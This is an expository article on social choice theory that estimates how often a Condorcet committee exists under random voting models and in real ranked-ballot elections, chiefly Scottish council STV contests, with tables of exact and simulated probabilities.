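For three candidates, the probability under IAC has an exact formula for any number of voters. Diss and Mahajne (2019), in *Social Acceptability of Condorcet Committees*, count the lists of totals for which {a, b} is the Gehrlein committee for two seats. They need this count as a denominator, because they are studying what share of such committees have members whom voters place high on their ballots. Multiplying their count by three, for the three possible pairs, and dividing by the number of all possible lists gives the probability that a committee exists. For an odd number of voters n, it simplifies to

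(15/16) × (n + 3)² / ((n + 2)(n + 4)).

For three voters, the probability is 27/28, or 96.4%, which matches the count of 2 cyclic lists out of 56. It falls towards 15/16, or 93.75%, as n grows.

For an even n, the formula is

(15/16) × n(n + 2)(n + 4) / ((n + 1)(n + 3)(n + 5)).

The limit is the same for even numbers of voters, but the probability is much lower in small electorates, because a tie with an outsider prevents a committee from existing. With four voters, the probability is 57.1%. It rises from 73.4% with ten voters to 94.2% with eleven, but only from 91.0% with 100 voters to 93.8% with 101. With 1,000 voters it is 93.5%, so ties hardly matter in a large electorate, though they do for a board of ten.

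With four candidates there are 24 rankings, and Bruns and colleagues treat a very large election as a list of 24 shares that add up to 1. These lists form a 23-dimensional space, since the last share follows from the others, and under IAC all of them are equally likely. Candidate a beats b if the twelve rankings with a above b have more than half of the total. Each such condition limits the lists to one side of a flat boundary, and the probability of an event is the fraction of the space's volume that meets all its conditions. The program Normaliz computes these volumes exactly.

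With four candidates, a Condorcet winner exists with probability 1717/2048, or 83.8%. A committee for three seats is equally likely, because reversing every ballot turns a Condorcet winner into a candidate who loses to each of the other three. Bruns and colleagues computed the volume for one full order, in which each candidate beats every higher-numbered one. Multiplying it by the 24 possible orders gives 76.0%. This is also the probability of a committee for two seats, which exists exactly when the majorities form a full order.

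The table gives the probability, in a large electorate, of each of the four patterns of majorities that four candidates can produce. It also lists the numbers of seats for which a committee exists under each pattern.

| Pattern | Seats with a committee | Fair coins | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 1, 2 and 3 | 37.5% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| One candidate above a cycle of three | 1 | 12.5% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
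| Cycle of three above one candidate | 3 | 12.5% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| All four in one block | none | 37.5% | 9.0% | 8.3% |

With four candidates, if a fair coin decides each pairwise contest, an election is as likely to have no Condorcet committee of size one, two or three as to have one of each size. Under impartial culture (IC) and impartial anonymous culture (IAC), an election is about eight or nine times as likely to have committees of all three sizes as to have none.

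Bruns and Ichim (2021), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, extended the method to five candidates, which requires a space of 119 dimensions because there are 120 possible rankings. Earlier five-candidate figures came from random sampling. A Condorcet winner exists with probability 75.26%. Reversing every ballot turns a Condorcet winner into a candidate who loses to the other four, so a Condorcet committee of four exists with the same probability.

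They also prove that under IAC any pattern of strict majorities that can occur has a positive probability in a large electorate. If every contest in a profile has a clear winner, small changes in the shares of the rankings don't change any result, so a whole region of profiles has that pattern. With three or more candidates, the probability that a Gehrlein committee of a given size exists is therefore always strictly between 0 and 1.

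Allowing voters to rank some candidates as equal makes a Condorcet committee more likely to exist. For four candidates, Bruns and Ichim allow all 74 such ballots except the one that ranks all four as equal. Their results imply that a Condorcet winner exists with probability 88.4%, up from 83.8% when ties are not allowed. Reversing every ballot shows that the probability is the same for a three-seat committee. Fourteen of the 74 ballots only divide the candidates into a better group and a worse group. If everyone voted this way, the margin between two candidates would be the difference between the numbers of voters who placed each of them in the better group. Those numbers put the candidates in order, so there could be no cycle.

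### Why the two models nearly agree

In a large electorate, a Condorcet winner is more likely under IAC than under IC, by 2.5 percentage points for three candidates, 1.4 for four and 0.4 for five. The gap shrinks because the number of possible rankings grows, from 6 with three candidates to 120 with five. Under IAC, the shares of the rankings are like the pieces of a stick cut at random points. The margin between two candidates is the combined length of the pieces that favor one minus that of the pieces that favor the other. One or two long pieces out of six can decide several contests at once, but no single piece out of 120 matters much, and the margins then behave like those under IC, with the same correlations of 1/3.

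With five or more candidates, IC and IAC are nearly the same test of how often committees exist, so agreement between them is little evidence about real electorates.

### Simulated elections

McCune and colleagues compared two multi-seat voting methods in simulated elections, and checked each election for a Gehrlein committee to see how often each method elected it. They covered three to six candidates and every number of seats from two to one fewer than the number of candidates. For each of these ten combinations, they generated 100,000 elections under each of two models, or two million in all. They stopped at six candidates because of computing time.

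Each election had 1,001 voters, all of whom ranked every candidate, so there were no ties.

IAC is harder to simulate than IC because its voters aren't independent. McCune and colleagues used a program based on an urn. In the standard version, the urn starts with one ball for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, casts that ranking, and returns the ball with another of the same kind. With three candidates, the second voter repeats the first voter's ranking with probability 2/7, and if so, the third repeats it with probability 3/8. All three therefore agree with probability 6/56 = 3/28, the same as under IAC.

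The lowest frequency was for six candidates and three seats, where a Condorcet committee existed in about 42% of the elections under IC. With 100,000 elections, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points either way. The strength and luck calculation, which assumes an unlimited number of voters, also gives about 42%. If a fair coin had decided each contest between two candidates, the frequency would have been 3.9%.

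McCune and colleagues repeated the simulations with other electorate sizes, including 501 and 801 voters, and the percentages changed by only one or two points. We should expect this for odd electorates of that size, since the exact IAC formula for three candidates is already within 0.01 percentage points of its limit at 101 voters.

Diss and colleagues also simulated elections with five and six candidates, using 100,000 voters and IAC, and computed exact values for three and four candidates. But their percentages measure how often each of five voting rules elects the Condorcet committee when one exists, not how often one exists.

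### How the frequency moves with candidates and seats

The next table gives the probability that a Gehrlein committee exists in a large electorate. The third column is k(m − k), the number of contests that the members must win.

| Candidates | Seats | Contests to win | Fair coins | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 75.0% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 3 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
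| 4 | 2 | 4 | 37.5% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 4 | 31.3% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 6 | 15.6% | about 59% | close to IC |
| 6 | 1 or 5 | 5 | 18.8% | 68.5% | close to IC |
| 6 | 2 or 4 | 8 | 5.9% | about 48% | close to IC |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 3.9% | about 42% | close to IC |

If the number of seats is fixed, each extra candidate makes a committee less likely, because the new candidate must either lose to every member or replace one. The probability falls faster when there are more seats. Under IC, going from four candidates to six lowers it from 82.5% to 68.5% for one seat and from 82.5% to about 42% for three.

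If the number of candidates is fixed, a Condorcet committee is least likely to exist when about half of them win seats. The main reason is that the members of a k-seat committee must win k(m − k) contests against the other candidates, where m is the number of candidates, and this number is largest when k is about half of m. With six candidates, the members must win five contests for one seat, eight for two and nine for three. There are also more possible committees near the middle, 20 with three members compared with six with one, but not enough to make up for the extra contests. If a fair coin decides each contest, going from one seat to two multiplies the number of possible committees by 2.5 but divides each one's chance of winning all its contests by 8.

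Under IC, the number of contests a committee must win is by itself a good guide to how likely one is to exist. Four candidates with two seats and five candidates with one seat both require four wins, and their probabilities are only a percentage point apart. When coin flips decide the contests, the probabilities differ more, at 37.5% and 31.3%, because there are six possible committees in the first case and five in the second.

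The strength and luck model also helps explain why committees of middle size are the least likely to exist. A committee of k usually exists when the kth strongest candidate is clearly stronger than the next. Strengths drawn at random from a bell curve are crowded near the centre and spread out at the ends. With six candidates, the average gap is 0.63 standard deviations between the strongest and the second, 0.44 between the second and the third, and 0.40 between the third and the fourth. A modest amount of luck in one contest is therefore more likely to let an outsider beat a member when there are three seats than when there is one.

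## How often a committee exists in real elections

McCune and colleagues found a Gehrlein committee with as many members as there were seats in 1,052 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, or 98.3%. A typical ward has seven candidates for three or four seats, so the committee's members must win twelve head-to-head contests against outsiders. When voters rank candidates at random, only about 42% of elections with six candidates and three seats have such a committee, even though it needs only nine wins.

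### Where the ballots come from

Checking whether an election has a Gehrlein committee requires the full set of ranked ballots. Most election offices publish only each candidate's votes at each stage of the count, and few head-to-head results can be worked out from those totals. According to McCune and colleagues, most places that use the single transferable vote (STV), including Ireland, Northern Ireland and New Zealand, don't release the ballots.

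Scotland's 32 councils are divided into wards, which have elected their councillors by STV since 2007, normally every five years. Machines count the votes, and since late 2012 the law has required officials to publish every distinct sequence of preferences and the number of voters who chose it. The rule applied retroactively to the elections held in May 2012.

Heriot-Watt University's *Details of data format and sources* shows part of one of these files, from a Highland ward where seven candidates stood for three seats. The file has 585 lines of votes. One line records 32 voters who ranked only Marianne Hutchison, Michael Baird and Hugh Morrison, in that order. Another records a single voter who ranked all seven candidates.

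The available ballot data is incomplete. *The Scottish Local Government Elections Order 2011* allows councils to count by-elections by hand, and the ballot data from those counts is usually missing. Most of the 2007 data is missing too. McCune and colleagues asked several councils for it, but the councils either didn't reply or said it was unavailable. They found ballots only for Glasgow's 21 wards, in an online library of preference data. Mollison's *Data from STV elections* also lists East Ayrshire for 2007 and three Irish constituencies for 2002.

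Of the 1,070 contests, 554 filled three seats and 508 filled four. Five contests filled two seats, and the other three filled five seats. From 2012 on, most contests had six, seven or eight candidates, and the median number of voters was 4,790.

### Why the totals differ

Papers that use these ballots give totals of 1,049, 1,070, 1,079 and 1,100 contests. The smallest total covers only the multi-seat contests from 2012 to 2022. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) adds 30 single-seat contests, nearly all by-elections, to get 1,079. McCune and colleagues leave out the single-seat contests and add Glasgow's 21 wards from 2007 to get 1,070. *Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) starts from all 1,100 and drops the 30 single-seat contests, which also leaves 1,070.

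Eighteen contests have no committee, whichever total we use. If these counts are all correct, all 21 Glasgow wards and all 30 single-seat contests have a committee, and so do 1,082 of the 1,100 contests overall, or 98.4%.

### One seat, two seats and the actual number

McCune and colleagues repeated the test on the same ballots with two seats and found a committee in 1,045 of the 1,070 contests. This result calls for some caution, because voters with only two seats to fill might have ranked the candidates differently.

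For one seat, a Gehrlein committee is a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted Condorcet winners in several collections of ranked ballots while testing a new voting method. Their Scottish collection also has 1,070 contests and almost the same average number of voters, so it is very probably the same set.

| Ballots | Seats | Elections | With a committee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
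| Scottish councils | as elected | 1,070 | 1,052 | 98.3% |
| Scottish councils | 2 | 1,070 | 1,045 | 97.7% |
| Scottish councils | 1 | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Utah city councils | as elected | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| United States | 1 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
| Australia | 1 | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 1 | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

In the Scottish ballots, the number of seats hardly affects how often a Condorcet committee exists, whereas in random ballots with six candidates, a committee is much less likely to exist for three seats than for one.

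A ward can have a committee for its actual number of seats even if it has no Condorcet winner. In 2022, eight candidates stood for three seats in West Garioch, a ward in Aberdeenshire. Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith each beat the other five candidates head-to-head, but they beat one another in a cycle. Todd and Volić's figures imply that Grant's only loss was by 9 votes, Smith's by 14 and Payne's by 70, in a ward with about 4,240 voters. These three form the Gehrlein committee for three seats, and there is no such committee for one or two seats.

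The American collection consists of 510 public elections and 28 elections of officers of the American Psychological Association. The Australian collection covers mayoral elections in New South Wales and state elections in New South Wales and Victoria. Public elections in three countries nearly always have a Condorcet winner.

The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. The polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. With so few voters, exact ties are common, and a candidate who ties with anyone isn't a Condorcet winner. Many of the polls also have nothing to do with politics. They are a poor guide to council elections, but they are a reason not to assume that ranked ballots will nearly always produce a Condorcet winner.

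### Utah

Several Utah cities have filled council seats since 2019 with a ranked method that elects one councillor at a time. Ballots are available for eight of these elections, seven with two seats and one with three. McCune and colleagues found a Gehrlein committee in all eight.

Eight elections are weak evidence on their own. If a committee existed in only 70% of such elections, there would still be about a 6% chance that all eight had one.

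The smallest is the 2021 election in Genola, where 378 voters ranked three candidates for two seats. McCune and colleagues print the whole profile, which gives these head-to-head results:

| Pair | Votes | Ballots that list neither |
|---|---|---|
| Robison against Hughes | 257–117 | 4 |
| Robison against Lundberg | 219–146 | 13 |
| Lundberg against Hughes | 184–179 | 15 |

The committee is {Lundberg, Robison}, but Lundberg beat Hughes by just five votes. Fifteen voters listed only Robison. If they had all ranked the other two as well, and at least eleven had put Hughes second, Hughes would have replaced Lundberg. Only an exact tie between Lundberg and Hughes would have left no committee, because Robison easily beats both.

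### Two wards without a committee

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) describe two of the 18 exceptions in detail in *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland*. They chose these wards because the STV counts there were so strange.

The first is Buckie, in the Moray council area, where four candidates stood for three seats in 2017. The winners were Tim Eagle, a Conservative, Gordon Cowie, an independent, and Sonya Warren of the Scottish National Party (SNP). Gordon McDonald, also of the SNP, came last. Graham-Squire and McCune used the same ballots to recalculate the result for other numbers of seats, and McDonald would have won a seat if there had been only one or two.

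STV for a single seat repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those ballots to the next remaining candidate listed. Once only McDonald and Eagle remained, each ballot that listed either counted for the one it ranked higher, so the final totals are their head-to-head result. McDonald beat Eagle by 1,462 to 1,431, and 247 voters listed neither. Eagle had the most first places, 1,060 of 3,140.

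Buckie isn't among the 14 Scottish contests that Todd and Volić list as having no Condorcet winner, so one candidate there beat the other three. Since there is no committee of three, nobody lost to all the others. Unless two candidates tied exactly, the three candidates below the winner must have beaten one another in a cycle. So Buckie has a committee for one seat but none for two or three. Reversing one result in the cycle would have produced a committee of each size.

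The second ward is Steòrnabhagh a Tuath, on the Isle of Lewis, where ten candidates stood for four seats in 2012 and 1,446 people voted. A committee would have had to win 24 contests against outsiders. The last seat went to an independent named MacAulay, who was less than four votes ahead of Ahmed of the SNP when the count dropped Ahmed. Three small changes to the ballots would each have given the seat to Ahmed:

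- Four voters ranked J. MacKay first and MacAulay second. If they had put MacAulay first, he would have lost his seat.
- Six voters ranked Ahmed first and Campbell second. If they had put Campbell first, Ahmed would have won.
- Four other voters ranked J. MacKay first and preferred Ahmed to MacAulay. If they had stayed at home, Ahmed would have won.

Voting theorists call these an upward monotonicity paradox, a downward monotonicity paradox and a no-show paradox. All three arise here from a very close third round, in which Campbell was eliminated with 92.51 votes, just behind J. MacKay with 95.81 (the fractions come from transfers of surplus votes). Each of the three changes puts J. MacKay behind Campbell, so J. MacKay is eliminated instead and the later transfers favour Ahmed.

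### Do close contests lack committees?

Graham-Squire and McCune infer that paradoxes tend to occur when the electorate is especially conflicted, and that the lack of a Gehrlein committee is a sign of such conflict. They suggest that anyone looking for paradoxes should start with the contests that have no Gehrlein committee.

The two wards are weak evidence for this, because Graham-Squire and McCune picked them for their paradoxes. The full database gives a fairer test. McCune and Graham-Squire searched the 1,049 multi-seat contests for the three paradoxes above and for the one in Buckie, where a candidate wins with fewer seats but loses with more. They found at least one paradox in 61 contests (5.8%), and in four of the 18 contests without a committee (22.2%).

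If paradoxes were no more common in contests without a committee, four or more of these 18 contests would have one only about 2% of the time, so the link is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, since four out of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to nearly 50%. Two of the four are the wards just described. Of the 61 contests with a paradox, 57 had a committee, so looking only at contests without a committee would miss nearly all the paradoxes.

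A more direct measure of closeness predicts paradoxes better. McCune and Graham-Squire looked for contests in which, at some stage of the count, three remaining candidates were within 5% of one another and included both an eventual winner and an eventual loser. They found 43, of which 13 (30.2%) had a paradox. This makes sense because the paradoxes arise when a few ballots change the order in which STV elects or drops candidates. Whether a Gehrlein committee exists depends on head-to-head results, which can be lopsided in a ward where the count is close. They can also be close in a ward that has a committee, as in Genola.

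In Scotland, contests without a Condorcet winner don't seem especially prone to paradoxes. Thirteen of the 14 such contests date from 2012 or later, and none of those 13 is on McCune and Graham-Squire's list of contests with paradoxes. This is weak evidence, though, because at the overall paradox rate of 5.8%, a group of 13 contests would contain no paradoxes nearly half the time.

In Todd and Volić's American collection, only a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, have no Condorcet winner. According to Graham-Squire and McCune, these are also the only single-seat elections known to have both an upward and a downward paradox.

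Each election has a cycle with at least one narrow result. In Minneapolis, Worlobah beat Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Gordon by 225 and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. In Oakland, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 and Resnick beat Manigo by 557. A few dozen voters could have removed either cycle by ranking the candidates differently. The three Minneapolis candidates each also beat both of the other candidates in the race, so they would have been the Gehrlein committee if the ward had had three seats.

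### What the counts assume about short ballots

Most Scottish voters rank only a few candidates. Bardal and colleagues report that of 5,485,379 ballots, about 14% rank a single candidate, 58% rank fewer candidates than there are seats, and 13% are complete. McCune and Graham-Squire found that the average ballot lists 2.98 candidates in a three-seat contest and 3.30 in a four-seat contest. The average grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising in four-seat contests from 2.84 with five candidates to about 4 with fourteen.

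All the Scottish and Utah committee counts treat the candidates a voter leaves unranked as tied for last place. If a voter ranks three of seven candidates, her ballot directly compares three of the 21 pairs. The convention adds twelve more, each between a ranked and an unranked candidate. The remaining six pairs are between unranked candidates, and the ballot counts for neither. So four fifths of the comparisons credited to this voter come from the assumption that she prefers every candidate she ranked to every candidate she didn't.

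Bardal and colleagues tested how much short ballots affect their own results by completing each ballot, using longer ballots that began the same way to choose each next name. Every possible committee met a standard test of proportional representation in 27.5% of contests with the original ballots and 21.8% with the completed ones. That test depends on whether large groups of voters put the same candidates at the top, not on whether one candidate beats another, so the small change is only mild reassurance that short ballots have little effect on the committee counts. The same completed ballots could be used to count Gehrlein committees directly.

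### The other two definitions

The counts also depend on comparing individual candidates rather than whole committees. If voters extend their rankings to committees by leximax or leximin, every Fishburn committee is a Gehrlein committee, so at most 1,052 of the Scottish contests have a Fishburn committee. This limit also holds when ballots don't rank every candidate, provided that a voter who ranks neither of two candidates is indifferent between committees that differ only in those two.

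The true number could be much lower. With seven candidates and three seats, the head-to-head results determine how a committee fares against only 12 of its 34 rivals. In Genola only one candidate missed out on a seat, so {Lundberg, Robison} is also a Fishburn committee under these extensions. Buckie has no committee of either kind.

Condorcet winning sets of the required size exist in all 1,070 contests. Bardal and colleagues set the threshold for objectors at n/k voters and found at least one locally stable committee in every contest. With two or more seats, n/k is at most half the voters, so every such committee is also a Condorcet winning set. In most contests, the best committee would still have been stable with a threshold roughly half as large. For three seats, this means that only about 13% to 20% of voters preferred the strongest outsider to every committee member.

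Many committees can pass this test at once. In a Midlothian ward in 2012, with seven candidates for three seats, 12 of the 35 possible committees were locally stable. A contest can have only one Gehrlein committee of a given size, so finding one in 98.3% of contests is a much stronger result than finding a locally stable committee.

### Ballots from larger fields

Almost all the evidence on committees of two or more comes from Scotland, where the same parties compete in many wards. McCune and colleagues knew of a few American STV elections with public ballots, but left them out because they also wanted to compare the winners' parties and those elections were non-partisan.

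Portland, Oregon, offers a much harder test. In November 2024 it used STV for the first time, to elect twelve councillors from four districts with between 16 and 30 candidates each. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) uses the full ballot record to study how competitive the districts were. With three seats and 30 candidates, the members of a Gehrlein committee would have to win 81 contests against outsiders, nearly seven times as many as in a typical Scottish ward.

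## Why random ballots understate the frequency

Random ballots produce a Gehrlein committee in about 42% of elections with six candidates and three seats, but 98.3% of Scottish contests have one. Switching from impartial culture (IC) to impartial anonymous culture (IAC), or from 1,001 voters to 501, barely changes the 42% figure, so the explanation must lie in how real people vote. Researchers have measured some of the likely causes, but mostly in surveys and for single winners.

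### Unequal candidates

Under IC, a voter is as likely to prefer a to b as b to a, so every contest is a tie on average and is decided by chance. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, point out that a larger electorate doesn't help, because there is no true majority to reveal.

Now suppose that each voter has a 52% chance of preferring a to b. Among 5,000 voters, we expect 2,600 to prefer a, which is 100 more than half. The standard error, the typical size of the random variation, is √(5,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 35 votes. A tie is therefore about 2.8 standard errors below the expected count.

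| Voters | Expected votes for a | Standard error | Distance from a tie | Chance that a fails to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.6 | 2.7 | 0.2 standard errors | 49% |
| 500 | 260 | 11.2 | 0.9 standard errors | 20% |
| 5,000 | 2,600 | 35.3 | 2.8 standard errors | 0.24% |

If three candidates each have this small advantage over four others, they must win 12 contests to form a committee. The chance of failing to win a given contest is 0.24%, so the chance of failing in any of the 12 is at most 2.9%. With 5,000 voters, a committee exists at least 97% of the time.

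Real candidates are unequal. Barbaro and Kurella (2025, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or presidential candidates. Under IC, each party or candidate is equally likely to take any place in a voter's ranking. Barbaro and Kurella rejected this for 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates.

Unequal support doesn't guarantee a Condorcet winner, because the majorities in a large electorate may form a cycle. If 40% of voters rank the candidates abc, 35% bca and 25% cab, then a beats b by 65 to 35, b beats c by 75 to 25 and c beats a by 60 to 40. A larger electorate makes this cycle more certain. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, notes that some authors thought IC gave the lowest possible probability of a Condorcet winner, and shows that other distributions of rankings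 can give much lower probabilities.

### A common ranking with errors

The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, avoids such cycles by assuming that all voters share a reference ranking and depart from it at random. A ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, for each pair of candidates that it orders differently from the reference ranking. If φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely and the model is the same as IC.

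Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that when φ is below 1, the probability that the top candidate in the reference ranking is the Condorcet winner approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Under IC, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists converges to a value below 1.

The same holds for committees. Suppose a is just above b in the reference ranking. Swapping the two in any ballot that puts a above b gives a ballot that disagrees with the reference ranking on exactly one more pair, so it is φ times as likely. A voter therefore prefers a to b with odds of 1 to φ. If φ is 12/13, the odds are 13 to 12, or 52% to 48%.

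The further apart two candidates are in the reference ranking, the larger the higher-ranked one's advantage, though with seven candidates and this φ only 59% of voters prefer the first to the last. With 5,000 voters, the top three still form a Gehrlein committee with probability about 99.8%, because only the contest between the third and fourth candidates is in real doubt.

Very weak agreement among voters could therefore account for the whole gap. But the model assumes this agreement without explaining it. It also fails if groups of voters have different reference rankings, since three groups with the rankings abc, bca and cab can produce a cycle.

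### Parties

Voters who support a party tend to rank its candidates together, so fewer majority contests are decided independently. Suppose six candidates belong to three parties of two. Each voter ranks the parties at random and keeps each party's candidates next to each other, in random order. Every contest is still a tie on average. But each candidate beats either both candidates of another party or neither, so only the three parties can form a cycle.

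When a large, odd number of voters rank three parties at random, the majority preferences among the parties form no cycle 91.2% of the time. The three-seat committee then consists of both candidates from the strongest party and whichever candidate from the second party beats the other. Grouping candidates by party is enough to raise the frequency of a Condorcet committee from 42% to 91.2%, even though no candidate is favored in advance.

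McCune and colleagues describe two wards that illustrate this. In Strathtay, in Perth and Kinross, two Conservatives, two SNP candidates and one Liberal Democrat stood for three seats in 2022. The Conservatives together received 34.9% of first preferences, and the other three candidates formed the Condorcet committee. In their first three places, 54.5% of voters ranked only those three candidates, so a majority never preferred a Conservative to a committee member.

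Nine candidates stood for four seats in St Andrews in 2012, and the Condorcet committee consisted of three Liberal Democrats and a Conservative. Two of the Liberal Democrats, Waterston and Sangster, were only seventh and eighth in first places. McCune and colleagues suggest that the Liberal Democrats occupied the middle ground between the Conservatives and the SNP. The third Liberal Democrat, Melville, had fewer first places than the SNP's McCartney but beat him head-to-head by 1,882 to 1,123, a far wider margin than IC would produce.

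Few Scottish wards divide into blocs as strictly as the three-party example. Bardal and colleagues found that 184 of the 1,070 contests (17.2%) had more than one group of voters who all ranked the same set of candidates above everyone else and were numerous enough to deserve a seat. Grouping may also occur without parties. In the non-partisan 2021 election in Lehi, Utah, 41.6% of ballots ranked the two committee members, Condo and Hancock, next to each other. Random complete rankings of the nine candidates would put them together 22% of the time.

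### Left and right

If all ballots are single-peaked on a left–right line and the number of voters is odd, a Condorcet committee of every size always exists. Calver and colleagues simulated 100,000 elections with 10,001 voters placed on such a line, first clustered around one point and then around two. With five candidates and two seats, the committee was the middle candidate and a neighbour in about 75% of elections in both cases, so polarisation hardly changed the committee's position.

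Real voters' preferences can't all be described by positions on one line. Barbaro and Kurella note that a large survey usually contains almost every possible ranking. In their statistical analysis, describing people's ratings took two dimensions in 34% of elections and three in 49%.

With two dimensions, a committee is certain to exist only in special cases. One is when voters prefer nearer candidates and are spread symmetrically, so that every line through some central point has half of them on each side. Of two candidates, the one closer to the centre then wins, because the points closer to him than to his rival include the centre and more than half the voters. The k candidates nearest the centre therefore form the committee. Barbaro and Kurella consider such symmetry highly unlikely in national elections, so cycles remain possible in theory.

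Barbaro and Kurella found only five cycles among 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates, or 0.06%. Under impartial culture, about 8.8% of trios cycle, which would give about 700. Regenwetter and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5% when random voters may also rank candidates as equal, which would give about 400. One of the five observed cycles, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the survey to correct for underrepresented groups of voters.

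Four of the five cycles were among parties below a Condorcet winner, and the fifth was the Peruvian one. Unless some parties tied exactly, majorities in the other 248 elections (98% of the surveys) put all the parties in a single order, so there was a Gehrlein committee of every size. The surveys covered between six and seven parties on average, about as many as there are candidates in a Scottish ward. The 98% agrees with the Scottish figure, though people may rate national parties more consistently than they rank local candidates.

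### Why a rough left–right order is enough

Suppose a left party L beats a middle party M, M beats a right party R, and R beats L. More than half the voters prefer L to M, and more than half prefer R to L. Voters with both preferences, who rank the parties RLM, must therefore outnumber voters with neither, who rank them in the reverse order, MLR. By the same argument, a cycle in the other direction requires LRM to be more common than MRL.

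A cycle can occur only if one of the two rankings that put the middle party last is more common than its reverse, which puts that party first. Many voters can therefore depart from the left–right pattern without producing a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella's closest case to a cycle is the Dutch election of 2017. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle if D66 still beat GroenLinks. But the only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, and only 50 of the 938 respondents held it. If 16 more people joined the sample, they would all need to hold this ranking to reverse both results, which is almost impossible.

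Regenwetter and colleagues found the same pattern in election surveys from Germany, France and the United States. They drew samples of 2 to 10,000 people, 10,000 samples of each size, and compared three parties or candidates. The contest in the 1976 German survey was so close that the leading party came first in only about 81% of samples of 2,000, but there were essentially no cycles. Samples of three people from that survey had a cycle 2% of the time, compared with 5.6% under IC. Among French Communists in 1988, 53% of whom gave the same ranking, none of the 10,000 samples of three had a cycle.

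Close contests reduce the chance that a committee exists far more when nothing connects voters' preferences. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers elections under IC in which every contest happens to be almost tied. The results then behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a cycle among three candidates rises from about 9% to 25%, and the probability of a committee with six candidates and three seats falls from about 42% to 3.9%.

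### Short ballots

Most Scottish voters rank only some of the candidates, and the counts treat the rest as tied for last. Candidate a's lead over candidate b is therefore the number of ballots that list a minus the number that list b, plus a's net lead on the ballots that list both. The difference in listings can't create a cycle by itself, because it ranks candidates by a single number, how many ballots list each one.

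Short ballots can therefore hide a cycle. In the earlier example, 40% of voters rank the candidates abc, 35% bca and 25% cab. If everyone lists only a first choice, a beats both b and c, and b beats c, so there is a committee of every size, but two of the three would not be Condorcet committees on full ballots.

Incomplete ballots can also create a cycle. Suppose that 35 voters rank the candidates abc, 20 bca, 25 cab and 20 bac. On full ballots, a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats c by 75 to 25 and a beats c by 55 to 45. If the 20 bac voters list only b, they no longer count in the contest between a and c, and c wins it by 45 to 35. The three candidates now form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet committee of one or two members.

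On balance, truncating random ballots makes cycles less frequent, but they are still common. If every voter lists three of seven candidates at random, the correlation between two contests that share a candidate rises from 1/3 to 31/75, or about 0.41. The same geometry as for complete rankings then gives a 4.7% probability of a cycle among any given three candidates, down from 8.8%. Seven candidates form 35 trios, so an election would still contain more than one cyclic trio on average.

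Barbaro and Kurella tested the effect of missing answers in their surveys. They first put unrated parties at the bottom of each person's ranking, as the Scottish counts do. They then replaced each missing rating with the party's median rating from other people. Sometimes a different party became the Condorcet winner, but cycles were about as rare as before. They also added small random amounts to all the ratings to break ties, and again found few cycles.

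This suggests that short ballots affect who belongs to a committee more than whether one exists. But the evidence is about national parties, and nobody seems to have counted Gehrlein committees on completed Scottish ballots. On a different question, McCune and Graham-Squire conjecture that short ballots probably make some paradoxes of the single transferable vote rarer than theory predicts.

### Small electorates and long lists

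In small electorates, random variation can hide slight preferences, and exact ties are common. If each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two candidates, the probability of an exact tie is 14.4% with 30 voters and 1.1% with 5,000. Caizergues and colleagues show that under IC, as the number of voters n grows, the probability that a given candidate is the Condorcet winner approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√n, with a term that depends on whether n is odd or even.

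Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, built small elections from sports results, music charts and other rankings, each with 30 voters and 15 candidates. A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of them. In another 8%, a candidate was unbeaten but tied with at least one other, so ties accounted for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

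The 86% figure is far above what random rankings give. In Elkind and colleagues' simulations with 15 candidates, only 39.6% of random profiles had a Condorcet winner even with 101 voters. One set of Boehmer and Schaar's elections, which ranked cities by 12 measures of the quality of life, had a Condorcet winner in only 37% of cases, far fewer than the rest. This makes sense if agreement among voters prevents cycles, since a city that does well on one measure need not do well on another.

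Ties may also explain much of the shortfall in the online polls that Todd and Volić studied. But those polls cover many subjects on which people may share no common scale, and the overall figure doesn't separate the two causes.

In every random model, a Condorcet committee is less likely to exist when there are more candidates. With a fixed number of voters, the probability falls toward zero as candidates are added. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) cites a result that, with three voters and many candidates, the probability of a Condorcet winner is proportional to one over the square root of the number of candidates, so four times as many candidates halve it. However, the number of candidates can't explain why Condorcet committees are more common in Scotland than in the simulations, because Scottish wards usually have more candidates than the simulated elections did.

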